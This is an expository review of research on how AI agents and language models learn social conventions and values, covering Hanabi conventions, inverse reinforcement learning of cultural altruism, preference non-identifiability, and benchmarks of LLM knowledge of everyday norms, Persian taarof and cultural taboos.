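Off-belief learning, which uses no human data, beat every method that used the released games. Human data may still be useful, because the agent whose training partner had learned from the full dataset did better still. That agent had an advantage, since the proxies came from the same dataset. But it scored about three points higher than the agent whose training partner had learned from only the 1,858 released games, which shows that those games were too few for that method.

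The methods differed in their networks as well as their data. The off-belief agent's network has a memory of earlier moves, while the agent trained with a clone used a simpler network without one. None of the methods in this comparison combined off-belief learning with the human games, although results from observationally augmented self-play suggest that a few observations can help an agent that already plays well.

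An agent could predict people's moves well and still play badly with them. Of the agents limited to the released games, the behavioural clone predicted human moves best but scored only 2.12. The off-belief agent predicted them less well but scored 21.04.

None of these results comes from games with live people. The proxies can respond to a partner's moves, but Dizdarević and colleagues say that only direct play can finally validate them. An average score also doesn't show whether the off-belief agent had found the H-Group's conventions or had done well without some of them.

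### The convention gap

Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, propose a way to detect the extra information in hints. They calculate the probability that each played card will fail, using only the literal meaning of the hints and the cards the player can see. The convention gap is the average of these probabilities minus the actual failure rate.

In their worked example, a player knows that a card is red or blue and that its number is between 2 and 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack has reached 3, so the player needs the red 2 or the blue 4. After subtracting every copy the player can see, the possibilities are:

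| Card | Copies unaccounted for | Playable? |
|---|---|---|
| **Red 2** | 1 | Yes |
| **Red 3, red 4 and red 5** | 1 of each | No |
| **Blue 2** | 1 | No |
| **Blue 4** | 2 | Yes |
| **Blue 5** | 1 | No |

Three of the eight copies are playable, so the literal risk of failure is 5/8, or 62.5%. If players made 100 plays with this risk and ten failed, the gap between the literal risk and the actual failure rate would be 62.5 − 10 = 52.5 percentage points.

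Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap should average zero over many games if three conditions hold: the shuffle is fair, the player uses only what has happened in the game, and the partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content. In two million simulated plays that met these conditions, the average gap was −0.01 points. If the first two conditions hold, a lasting gap therefore shows that the partner's choices carried extra information. It does not prove that the players shared a convention, because a partner who prefers to hint at playable cards also produces a lasting gap.

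The researchers applied the measure to 9,017 plays by 155 people on hanab.live, and to off-belief agents playing with copies of themselves:

| Players | Literal risk of failure | Actual failure rate | Convention gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Level 1** | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.57 |
| **Level 2** | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.40 |
| **Level 3** | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.91 |
| **Level 4** | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.88 |
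| **Level 5** | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.68 |
| **People** | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.16 |

Higher levels chose plays that looked riskier on a literal reading, but levels 2 and above failed less often than level 1. People's plays looked the riskiest on that reading.

A larger gap does not mean better play. In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) report that level 5 averaged 24.16 points, compared with 18.52 for the human games, some of which ended at zero. In the games that Dizdarević and colleagues released, none of which ended at zero, people averaged about 23.4 points and still had a slightly larger gap, at +27.62.

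The gap between literal risk and failure rate also depends on the partner. Fukushima and colleagues examined older recordings of 228 people playing with three hand-written agents. The literal risk of people's plays was similar with all three, between 38% and 41%. But the plays failed 14.4% and 17.6% of the time with the two agents that chose hints by reasoning about intentions, and 34.4% of the time with the third, which did not.

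Reading too much into a partner's moves can be worse than reading them literally. When Fukushima and Puphal paired level 5 with level 1, level 5 kept playing cards immediately after a colour hint, as it would when paired with a copy of itself. Its failure rate on those plays rose from about 1% to 13.3%, because level 1's hints did not carry the meaning level 5 inferred. The pair averaged 19.33 points, while two level 1 agents averaged 21.09.

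### Where people and agents differ

Fukushima and Puphal then sorted the plays by situation. The gap was almost the same for people (+40.9 points) and level 5 agents (+40.3) when they played a card immediately after a colour hint that pointed to it, the situation that level 5 entered most often. The agents had learned that a colour hint usually means "play this card" without ever seeing a human game.

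The largest difference came when a hint pointed to one card and the player then played another. When the hint was a colour, the gap was +61.3 points for people and +13.7 for level 5. The clearest cases match the finesse, in which the player responds with a card that no hint has pointed to. People made 193 such plays after colour hints. The literal risk of failure was 69.6%, but only 5.7% (about 11) failed. Level 5 rarely made such plays, and its gap on them was only +6.1 points.

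These indirect hints account for roughly 2.1 points of the 4.5-point difference between people and level 5, or a little under half. Fukushima and Puphal say that the human advantage is concentrated in these hints, which is true of the size of the gap on each play, but the plays are rare. Multiplying each gap by how often the situation arises gives about 2.2 points of the human total of 26.16, and less than 0.1 points of level 5's total. The rest of the 4.5 points is the net result of other differences. For example, people gained more from cards that they had received hints about earlier, while level 5 more often played a card straight after a colour hint.

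It is not clear why the agents failed to learn the finesse. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that the training method may be unable to express it. Each level interprets hints as if the previous level had given them, and level 1 does not hint at one card to get another played. If no level starts doing this, the next level has nothing to build on. Adding more levels may not help, since indirect hints remained rare at all five levels.

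Teaching could explain how people overcome this difficulty, because a player who has read the rule doesn't have to discover it from a partner's moves. The gap was still +22.1 points among pairs who had only one recorded game together and whose players each appeared in at most two recorded games. This fits the idea that players arrive with a shared system, although some of these pairs may have played together before the recordings began.

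In older recordings of people playing with hand-written agents, plays of cards that no hint had pointed to failed 84.3% of the time, more often than the literal risk of 72.2%. Among human pairs on hanab.live, such plays failed 22.3% of the time, against a literal risk of 68.5%. The two groups differed in their players as well as their partners, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of teaching. It does show how often such plays fail when the partner's hints don't support them.

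The results describe one community that publishes its conventions. Fukushima and Puphal found nearly the same pattern in the games released by Dizdarević and colleagues, but those games came from the same website and community. People who play at home or use another system of conventions might show a smaller gap or a different pattern.

### What clones of human play lose

Agents that don't work out the finesse themselves might learn it by copying people. Fukushima and Puphal tested this by training a behavioural clone on 1,700 of the released games. They trained a second clone in the same way on games between level 5 agents, to check whether any failure came from cloning itself.

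The human clone learned the common convention. When it played its newest card immediately after a colour hint pointed to it, its gap was +59.9 points, about the same as level 5's. But it lost the conventions that set people apart:

| Situation | People | Human clone |
|---|---|---|
| **Playing a card after a colour hint to another card** | +61.3 | −5.7 |
| **Playing a card after a number hint to another card** | +41.1 | −8.1 |
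| **Playing the newest card when no hint has pointed to it** | +48.8 | −32.0 |

In the last situation, the clone failed 95.5% of the time. It had learned that people sometimes play a card they know nothing about, but it had not learned when they do so. The clone of level 5, trained on the same amount of data, kept most of its source's pattern, so the method can preserve conventions that appear often enough.

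However, part of the loss may come from the partner. The human clone scored zero in every game with a copy of itself, so the researchers measured its conventions in games with level 5. Level 5 seldom hints at one card to get another played, so an H-Group member who responded to its hints with a finesse might fail too. Fukushima and Puphal argue that the partner cannot be the whole explanation, because the clone of level 5 played with the same partner and did not show such a large negative gap on new cards, but that clone had never learned to expect a finesse. A better test would pair the human clone with someone who uses H-Group hints.

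The amount of data probably matters as well. In the released games, about 1% of plays, or roughly one every four games, follow a colour hint to another card. The clone's training data would have included a little over 400 such plays, not all of them finesses. The full two-player dataset would contain more than 25,000 if they are equally common there.

Fukushima and Puphal did not test the proxies from the challenge, which were trained on far more games and then improved with reinforcement learning. Those proxies may have kept the finesse, but if they lost it, an agent could score well with them and still confuse an H-Group member who expected it to understand indirect hints. Dizdarević and colleagues checked how often the proxies gave hints and how much information they had about the cards they played, and both figures closely matched human play. But these averages could match even if the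 proxies mishandled a convention that applies to 1% of plays.

### Learning from the written rules

A machine could also learn the H-Group's conventions as people do, by reading them. Dizdarević and colleagues tried this with DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025. When given a description of the current game but no conventions, it averaged 5.43 points playing with the two-player proxies. Adding a description of the H-Group's conventions raised the average to 9.91, but the model still scored zero in at least half its games. In three-player games, the description raised the average only from 14.38 to 14.62. The researchers ran only 100 games for the language model, so these figures are less precise than the others.

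The low scores do not necessarily mean that the model failed to understand the conventions. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) compared the scores of language models playing with copies of themselves to those from 80,699 human games. The best models, which included OpenAI's o3, reached the lower quartile of human scores but not the median, so they had trouble playing Hanabi well even when they didn't have to fit in with people. DeepSeek-R1 may have understood what a finesse was and still lost track of which cards it had received hints about. Newer models may do better at both.

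## Can a machine learn a culture's values by watching its members?

Hanabi players all want a high score, so a newcomer only has to learn how they signal to one another. Groups can also differ in what their members want, for example in how much of their own gain they will give up to help someone else. Inverse reinforcement learning can estimate such differences from behaviour, but only by assuming something about how people act on what they want.

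### How choices reveal a weight

Suppose a player can give up a point so that another player gains something. A simple description of what the player wants is

*r* = *x* + *wy*,

where *x* is the player's own gain, *y* is the other player's gain and *w* is the weight the player puts on it. A player with a weight of 0 cares only about their own points, and a player with a weight of 1 counts both players' points equally. Giving costs 1, so it is worthwhile when *wy* is greater than 1:

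| Other player's gain | The player gives if |
|---|---|
| **4** | *w* is above 0.25 |
| **2** | *w* is above 0.5 |
| **1** | *w* is above 1 |

A player who gives when the other gains 4, but not when the other gains 2, must have a weight between 0.25 and 0.5.

Real people are less consistent, so researchers usually assume that people choose the better option more often, but not always. In this game, the usual rule is

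log(chance of giving / chance of keeping) = (*wy* − 1) / *T*,

where *T* measures how erratic the player is. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists and machine-learning researchers arrived at closely related versions of this rule independently.

Suppose a player gives a quarter of the time when the other gains 1. The odds of giving are one to three, and the logarithm of one third is about −1.1, so *w* = 1 − 1.1*T*. If *T* is 1, the weight is −0.1 and the player is slightly spiteful, but if *T* is 0.5, the weight is 0.45 and the player is fairly generous. A different kind of choice can determine both values. If the same player gives half the time when the other gains 2, the two options must be equally attractive, so *w* is 0.5 and *T* is about 0.46.

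Once a machine has learned such weights, it can apply them in new situations. Rawat and Rust describe a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills and scenery. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. Rawat and Rust know of no larger published application of the method. Route choice suits the method because engineers can safely assume that most travellers are trying to reach their destination.

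### The onion-sharing game

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) used inverse reinforcement learning to study a difference between two cultural groups. They recruited 300 US adults online, 190 of whom identified as white and 110 as Latino. Based on earlier research, they expected the Latino group to be more altruistic.

The participants played a version of *Overcooked* in which two cooks have separate kitchens and separate scores. The cook on the left has onions close to the stove, while the cook on the right has to walk much further for them. The left cook can help by putting an onion on a bridge between the kitchens, but this takes time away from making soup. Each participant played three one-minute rounds and had the easier kitchen in the first and third. Participants did not know that the other cook was a bot. It called for help whenever it passed the bridge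 empty-handed.

In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered, or about one for every four soups. White participants shared 0.14, or about one for every seven. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001). *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reported the difference as 0.40 standard deviations, which researchers usually count as small to medium.

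The researchers then took every stretch of the first round in which a participant picked up an onion and put it down. There were 2,958 of these, and 476 ended with the onion on the bridge. They trained one agent on the Latino participants' records and one on the white participants'. For comparison, they trained a third agent only on records of sharing and a fourth only on records of not sharing. Training worked as follows:

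1. Start with a neural network that assigns a reward to each situation. It receives 18 numbers, which describe such things as where the cook is, whether there is an onion on the bridge and whether the other cook has one.
2. Train an agent to earn as much of this reward as possible.
3. Compare how often the agent and the people reach each situation.
4. Raise the reward for situations that people reach more often than the agent, lower it for those they reach less often, and repeat.

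The rewards learned from both groups assigned a high value to onions in the cook's own pot. The reward learned from Latino participants assigned a higher value than the other group's did to an onion on the bridge and to the other cook holding an onion.

The researchers compared the agents by dividing the average learned reward along a path that ends in sharing by the average along a path that ends in cooking. The agent trained only on sharing had the highest ratio, followed by the Latino-trained agent, the white-trained agent and the agent trained only on not sharing. The Latino-trained agent also had a higher ratio than the white-trained agent in six new kitchen layouts, without further training. The ratio measures how much the learned reward favours sharing, not how many onions an agent gave away, although the University of Washington (2025) announced that the Latino-trained agent gave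 away more onions.

### From onions to money

For a harder test, Oliveira and colleagues put the agents in a new game about money. The agent starts with 5 units and another player with 2. At each of 100 steps, both have expenses of 1 unit, or occasionally 2. Both also receive occasional payments, which are 5, 10 or 15 units for the agent but only 2 for the other player. The agent decides at each step whether to donate a unit.

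The researchers converted the onion rewards into money rewards by hand. They treated "onions in pot" as "I have the resource" and "other agent has onion" as "the other agent has the resource". The agent earns a reward of 1 at every step when it has money, and a smaller reward if the other player has money. It loses 1 when its own balance reaches zero.

A rough calculation shows what the learned weights imply. Suppose a donation keeps the other player in money for one extra step but could leave the agent without money for one step. Running out costs the agent 2, because it loses its usual reward of 1 and pays the penalty of 1. A donation is therefore worthwhile if the added chance of running out is less than half the weight:

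| Agent | Weight on the other player having money | Highest added risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| **Not sharing** | 0 | 0% |
| **White-trained** | 0.08 | 4% |
| **Latino-trained** | 0.27 | 13.5% |
| **Sharing only** | 1 | 50% |

The Latino-trained agent donated more often than the white-trained one. This was almost bound to happen once the researchers carried the weights over to the new game, because that game directly rewards an agent for the other player's money in proportion to its weight.

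No human participants played the money game, so nobody has checked whether people would behave the same way. Oliveira and colleagues suggest that comparison as future work, and say a mismatch would mean the agent was not aligned with the culture. As a reason to expect surprises, they cite evidence that Maasai men in East Africa play a standard trust game differently when researchers describe it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. A machine could not infer from a general weight on other people's gains that a particular situation calls for such a gift.

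### Two groups and one game

The study is evidence that inverse reinforcement learning can pick up a difference in average behaviour between two groups of people. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that supervised imitation could also have reproduced each group's average in the original game, so the argument for learning rewards depends on the results from the new layouts and the money game.

It is less clear how much the study shows about learning a culture. Altruism varies by degree and is not an arbitrary convention. A cook gains nothing by sharing exactly as many onions as others in the group. An agent that slightly misjudges a group's generosity gives away a few onions too many or too few, but one that drives on the wrong side of the road may cause a crash.

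The researchers also defined the groups in advance. They counted anyone born in Latin America, or with ancestors from there, as Latino, although all the participants lived in the United States. The study's test statistic implies that group membership accounted for only about 4% of the variation in sharing. In the 2023 version, a model that also included gender, age and political orientation explained just 8%. Most of the variation was between members of the same group, so an agent that learns a group's average will misjudge many of its members.

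Gender may account for part of the measured difference. Women made up 78% of the white group but only 52% of the Latino group. Oliveira and colleagues found that men shared more than women, by a margin about twice as large as the difference between the cultural groups. The larger share of men in the Latino group could therefore explain a third or more of the raw difference between the groups. The researchers report that the cultural difference remained significant when they controlled for gender, but they do not describe a similar adjustment to the agents' training data.

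Sharing also changed with experience. In the second round, participants had the harder kitchen, and half had a partner who gave them onions. That half then shared about twice as much in the third round as in the first, while the rest hardly changed. By the third round, the difference between the cultural groups was no longer statistically significant. The agents learned only from the first round, so they could not learn that people give more after someone has helped them.

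Every participant received the same payment regardless of how many soups they delivered, so the weights measure how readily people gave up game points. The researchers note that the difference between the groups might be larger or smaller if sharing cost participants money.

Rajesh Rao, the senior author, told the University of Washington that he expects the approach to scale with more data and more variety. He also said that a company could tune a model to a culture before deploying it there. More data would estimate each group's average more precisely, but that average would not describe an individual member any better.

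### One behaviour, many goals

A deeper difficulty is that the researchers recorded what participants did but did not ask about their beliefs or intentions. A participant who kept every onion may have cared little about the other cook or may not have noticed the calls for help, and no amount of behaviour data can show which.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved a general version of this point in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person by a goal *R* and a decision rule *p*, which turns goals into behaviour and includes all the person's biases, habits and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour π, and a pair (*p*, *R*) fits if *p*(*R*) = π.

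Suppose a dinner guest always refuses the first offer of more food and accepts the second. All of these pairs fit:

| What the guest wants | How she decides | What a helpful host should do |
|---|---|---|
| **More food** | She refuses once out of politeness | Offer twice |
| **No more food** | She refuses, then gives in when the host insists | Offer once |
| **Nothing in particular** | She repeats a habit | Anything |
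| **To refuse and then accept** | She does whatever she wants at that moment | Offer twice |
| **To go without food** | She always acts against her own wishes | Offer nothing |

Behaviour alone cannot rule out any goal. Any goal can be paired with a decision rule that ignores it and always produces the observed behaviour, and together they fit the data.

American drivers might keep to the right because they want to be on the right or because they want to be on the same side as everyone else. Watching them in Britain would settle which, provided that they act sensibly on what they want. But the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe remains even if the observer already knows what a person would do in every possible situation, because many pairs of preferences and ways of acting on them would still fit that behaviour.

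A natural response is to choose the simplest explanation. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a pair, and show that this does not help. A program for the habit explanation needs little more than a description of the behaviour. Reversing both parts of any pair also adds almost nothing to its length. If −*p* is the rule that pursues the opposite of whatever goal it receives, then

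−*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π.

The explanation that a guest wants food and acts sensibly is about as simple as the explanation that she wants to go hungry and always does the opposite of what she wants.

They also conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the strange ones, because it has to specify which of a person's actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. The whole argument depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the correct explanation is very short.

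The result matters less for a machine that only has to copy a custom. A robot guest could learn to refuse food once and then accept it, without any theory of what people want. A robot host has a harder task, because it has to decide whether a guest who refuses is still hungry.

### Assumptions that help

People judge what others want every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that do not come from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as sensible behaviour.

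Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that people say and do what gets them what they want, apart from random errors. A robot that assumes this will misread a polite guest. Suppose the custom is to refuse food twice and accept the third offer. If the robot treats each answer as a separate, slightly erratic choice between eating and not eating, it counts two refusals and one acceptance, so the odds of accepting are one to two. With *T* equal to 1, it estimates the value of more food to the guest as log(1/2), or about −0.7, and concludes that a hungry guest mildly dislikes the food. A robot that stops offering after the first refusal will see only refusals, and will become more confident in the wrong answer with each dinner.

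The robot does better if it assumes that a refusal may be part of a custom. Suppose again that half of all guests want more food, and that the household is equally likely to take a refusal literally or to expect one polite refusal. A first refusal doubles the odds of the polite custom, which raises its probability to two thirds. Under that custom, half the guests who refuse a first offer want more, so there is a one in three chance that this guest does, and another offer does little harm.

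This calculation assumes that hungry people want food, that guests follow one of two rules, and that the rule belongs to the household while appetite varies from guest to guest. Most people would accept all three, but the second leaves out the guest who does not want more but gives in when the host insists. To tell this guest from the polite one, the robot could watch whether a guest takes seconds when she serves herself and nobody is urging her to eat. If she does, she probably wanted them at the table too. But this also assumes that her appetite does not depend on who is watching.

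Armstrong and Mindermann give a similar example about poker. Alice calls Bob's bet and stays in the hand. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. She takes the same action in both cases, although her goals are opposite. Seeing her play when she already knew Bob's cards would help distinguish them, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that interpreting people's behaviour this way already involves many assumptions. An observer could also look inside Alice's decision process, if they knew what its parts meant.

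The right assumptions may vary between cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which American and Indian participants gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. A robot designed by people from a culture where guests who say "no" mean it may start with the wrong idea of how a sensible guest behaves elsewhere.

People who are still learning a custom also make it harder to infer. A visitor who accepts the first offer may not know that the household expects a refusal. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how to infer someone's goals while that person's behaviour is still improving. They prove that some methods have guarantees under particular assumptions about how the person learns, and that no such guarantee is possible in other cases.

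### Finding groups in people's preferences

Instead of assigning people to groups in advance, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) let a program form the groups from people's preferences. Their paper, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, extends a method from *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) to tasks that involve a series of actions.

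They describe person *j* by a reward that adds up several values:

*Rⱼ* = sum over values *v* of *wⱼᵥ* × *Rᵥ*.

Here *Rᵥ* measures how well an action serves value *v*, such as safety, and *wⱼᵥ* is the weight that person *j* puts on that value. The onion formula has the same structure, with the cook's own gain and the other cook's gain in place of the values. *Rᵥ* is the same for everyone, and the program sorts people into groups with similar weights.

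The program looks for groups that represent their members well and differ clearly from each other. Suppose 60 people put more weight on speed and 40 put more on safety. They all compare the same ten pairs of routes, and the 60 and the 40 disagree about five of them. A single value system based on the majority would match all of the 60's answers and half of the 40's, so it would represent 80% of the answers correctly. Two value systems would represent 100%. Adding a third that copied one of the first two would leave that figure unchanged and reduce the program's measure of how far the groups differ to zero.

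This method asks people questions as well as watching them. Each person compares two courses of action overall, then on each value separately. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues consider it risky to learn values from behaviour alone, because the resulting reward may separate the best actions from the rest without ranking the rest. Records of polite guests, for example, show what guests normally do, but not whether accepting too soon is worse than refusing too often.

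A related project, *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026), does use demonstrations, combined with comparisons. The researchers tested the method on simulated firefighters and on route choices in a network modelled on Shanghai's roads. Correlations between values in the road network made the weights harder to learn. If the safest route is usually also the fastest, a driver who takes it reveals little about which of the two matters more. Both projects used simulations, so neither shows that the methods would find meaningful groups in a real society.

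The method for societies also assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means and differ mainly in how much it matters to them. The researchers give medicine as an example of a field with such agreement. This assumption often fails for conventions. For example, two households may care equally about politeness but disagree about whether accepting food at once is polite or greedy.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues propose a measure called coherence that could reveal the problem. It is the average share of comparisons on which individuals agree with the common ranking for a value. If 60 of a town's 100 households think it more polite to refuse first and 40 think it more polite to accept at once, no common ranking can score above 60% on that question. A robot waiter with exact data on how much every household values politeness could still be unable to determine when to offer more food.

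## What do language models learn about local conventions from human text?

Language models learn from written accounts of far more social occasions, such as dinners, than researchers could observe directly. They have learned a great deal about what people approve of, but less about how approval differs from place to place. They also often fail to act on customs that they can identify when asked.

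### Next-word prediction as imitation

A language model trains by predicting each word of a text from the words before it. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which may be parts of words.) Training adjusts the model to maximise

sum over *t* of log *p*(*wₜ* | *w*₁, …, *wₜ*₋₁),

where *wₜ* is the word at position *t*. This is behavioural cloning. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the word that the writer chose next. The model learns from population-level data, because the text comes from a huge number of writers.

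Language models copy people's writing. Unlike driving records, which show what drivers did, text includes only what somebody thought worth mentioning. For example, few people write that every car on the way to work kept right, but they may well mention the one that didn't.

Suppose that at 900 of 1,000 dinners in a town, guests refuse food once before accepting it, and at the other 100 they accept immediately. Writers describe one in 100 of the ordinary dinners and one in five of the surprising ones. That produces nine accounts of refusal and 20 of immediate acceptance. A model that only counted accounts would estimate that guests accept immediately 69% of the time, when the true figure is 10%.

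A model can do better than that if the accounts include reactions. Some of the 20 accounts may mention that the host looked shocked, and an etiquette guide may state the rule outright.

After training chatbots to predict the next word, companies train them further to make their answers helpful and harmless. A chatbot therefore does not purely imitate human writers, and its mistakes may come from either stage of training.

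### Ratings of everyday conduct in the United States

The strongest evidence that models learn norms from text comes from *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025). The study used a survey of 555 people in the United States, which combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus or reading in church. Each participant rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

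The researchers asked four models to estimate the average American rating for every scenario. They then compared each model's average error with the distance between each participant's own ratings and the group's averages:

| Model | Average error (points) | Participants it outperformed | Participants it outperformed when its estimates were rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.5** | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
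| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| **GPT-5** | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The last column is the fairer comparison, because participants could give only whole numbers.

The comparison still favours the models, because they estimated the average while the participants gave their own ratings. If half a group rates a behaviour 3 and the other half rates it 7, the average is 5. A model that answers 5 makes no error, while every participant is 2 points off, even if they all know that opinion is divided.

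A follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, removed this difference by asking 320 people to estimate the averages too. Six models still clearly outperformed the average person. Combining people's estimates made them much more accurate because people made different mistakes. Combining several models helped little, since they tended to make the same ones.

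Some of those shared mistakes may come from what people choose to write about. In the first study, participants rated kissing at the movies 4.57 on average, while the four models' estimates ranged from 6.11 to 7.53. Strimling and colleagues suggest that books and films over-represent romance in cinemas and under-represent its effect on people sitting nearby. Three of the models also underrated reading in church. The researchers think that participants had hymns and prayers in mind, whereas the models' estimates fit someone reading alone. Most writers don't explain that congregations read prayers together because the practice is so ordinary.

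High accuracy in one country does not show that a model has learned arbitrary conventions. Shouting in a cinema disturbs the audience in any country, so a model could predict how Americans rate it without knowing anything about them. *CultureForest* (2026) describes a similar problem in a test of local customs. One model correctly judged a behaviour inappropriate without referring to the local rule, apparently because the rule matched general business ethics. Researchers have to compare places to find out what a model has learned about a particular one.

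### The same test in 90 societies

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compares human ratings of everyday behaviours with language models' estimates of those ratings. More than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 15 behaviours in each of ten situations on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated the average rating in each society.

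Within a typical society, the models distinguished acceptable from unacceptable behaviour well, and their estimates correlated with the survey averages at 0.83 to 0.87. But when individual scenarios were compared across societies, the average correlation was only 0.23 to 0.33. A correlation of 0.33 accounts for about 11% of the variation.

Both results can be true because societies agree about so much. Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025) reports that the survey found the similarities between societies to be much greater than the differences. Suppose people in one country rate talking at a funeral −2.0 and talking at a party 2.2, and people in another rate them −1.6 and 1.8. A model that answers −1.8 and 2.0 for both countries is off by only 0.2 points each time, but its answers don't show which country is stricter about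 funerals.

The models underestimated how much societies differ. Their estimates varied less than half as much across societies as the survey averages did.

Eriksson and colleagues also repeated the comparison with individual respondents. GPT-5 came closer to the group's ratings than 55% of respondents did in the average society, with a range of 5% to 94% across societies. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average, at 82%. These averages are well below the 96% or more in the American study, although the two studies used different scenarios, scales and samples. The models also rated behaviour as less acceptable overall than people did, which added to their errors.

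The survey is a limited benchmark because it relied on volunteers, about 70% of them students, rather than representative samples. But when the researchers asked GPT-5 specifically about university students, its answers still had a correlation of only 0.30 with students' ratings across societies.

Human text also comes from different periods. The researchers used an earlier survey of 26 of the societies to check whether the models could tell how ratings had changed over about twenty years. Guessing that every behaviour had become more acceptable would have been right for 56% of the scenarios. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right for 65%, and the other three models for 46–52%.

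### A test of ritual politeness

Ratings of this kind do not show whether a model can take part in a convention. Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025), in *We Politely Insist*, tested whether models can do so with taarof, a Persian system of ritual politeness. People who practise taarof decline offers they would like to accept, insist on paying and play down compliments. The other person is expected to insist in return. Taarof is a real and more elaborate version of the household example, where a hungry guest says no.

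The researchers identified 30 types of taarof from 15 academic and cultural references. They wrote 100 scenarios, each with an expected response, and used GPT-4 to produce variations, for a total of 450. Five native speakers reviewed them.

In one scenario, a boss gets up to pour some coffee and offers some to an employee, who should decline at first. In another, an employee brings a traditional tea to a meeting and offers some to the chief executive, who should accept, because declining could seem disrespectful. Taarof is out of place in about 30% of the scenarios, so a model cannot succeed by always declining.

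Five models from 2024 played the second person in each scenario. GPT-4 judged whether their replies met the expectation, and agreed with human judges on 94% of a sample of 50. For comparison, the researchers gave 30 of the scenarios to three groups of 11 people:

| | Met the expectation when taarof was expected | Met the expectation when taarof was out of place |
|---|---|---|
| **Native Persian speakers** | 81.8% | 90.9% |
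| **Heritage speakers** | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| **Non-Iranians** | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| **Language models, prompted in English** | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models did about as well as people from outside the culture. Their replies were usually polite by general standards. A politeness classifier rated 84.5% of the replies from Llama 3, a small open-weight model, as polite, but only 41.7% of its replies met expectations in situations that called for taarof. A common mistake was to accept an offer graciously and at once.

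Even native speakers departed from the expected response almost a fifth of the time. The expected responses came from written descriptions of taarof, and everyday conduct may be looser or more varied. The benchmark therefore measures agreement with a written account of the custom, which native speakers reviewed, rather than with what Iranians do.

Examples helped a great deal. On the scenarios that the researchers kept for testing, Llama 3's score when taarof was expected rose as follows:

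- **No examples:** 37.2%
- **Twelve examples in the prompt:** 57.6%
- **Further training on good replies:** 59.0%
- **Further training on pairs of good and bad replies:** 79.5%

The last method also raised the score when taarof was out of place, from 63.0% to 70.4%, so the model had not simply learned to refuse. However, the test scenarios came from the same collection as the training scenarios, and GPT-4 both helped write the training replies and judged the results. The gain might be smaller in conversations not designed around taarof.

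The effect of 12 examples is consistent with the earlier experiments in which an agent that could already play by several conventions needed only a few observations. Gohari Sadr and colleagues similarly conclude that the examples activated some knowledge of the custom that the model already had.

### Knowing a custom and acting on it

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models*, tested the same models separately on their knowledge of cultural taboos and their behaviour. They collected 2,021 taboos from 77 countries and territories, including the Chinese taboo on giving a man a green hat, which implies that his partner has been unfaithful.

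For each taboo, they wrote two main kinds of question. A direct question asks whether something is acceptable, such as whether one can give a Chinese man a green hat. A trap question is an ordinary request in which a careless answer would break the taboo, and nothing in the request mentions that the taboo exists. These are the shares of taboos that two models recognised in direct questions but broke in their answers to trap questions:

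| Language of the question | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| **English** | 68% | 63% |
| **Chinese** | 76% | 49% |
| **Spanish** | 64% | 61% |

In English, GPT-4o-mini recognised about 95% of the taboos and broke 71% of those it recognised.

The true gap may be smaller. GPT-4o-mini answered only 76% of the direct questions correctly, so a model seems to have been counted as recognising a taboo even if it got some questions about it wrong. It also objected to harmless behaviour in 20% of a separate set of questions, so some of its correct answers may have come from general caution. These factors are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable model, was the least likely to object to harmless behaviour, yet it gave unsafe answers to 87% of the trap questions in English.

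A direct question names the custom, so the model only has to judge it, but a trap question requires the model to notice that a custom is relevant. Further training on trap questions with good answers made the model much more likely to notice, and cut the share of taboos that Qwen3-8B recognised but broke from 63% to 22% in English. Training on trap questions alone also made the model overcautious, so He and colleagues mixed in questions based on an international survey of values.

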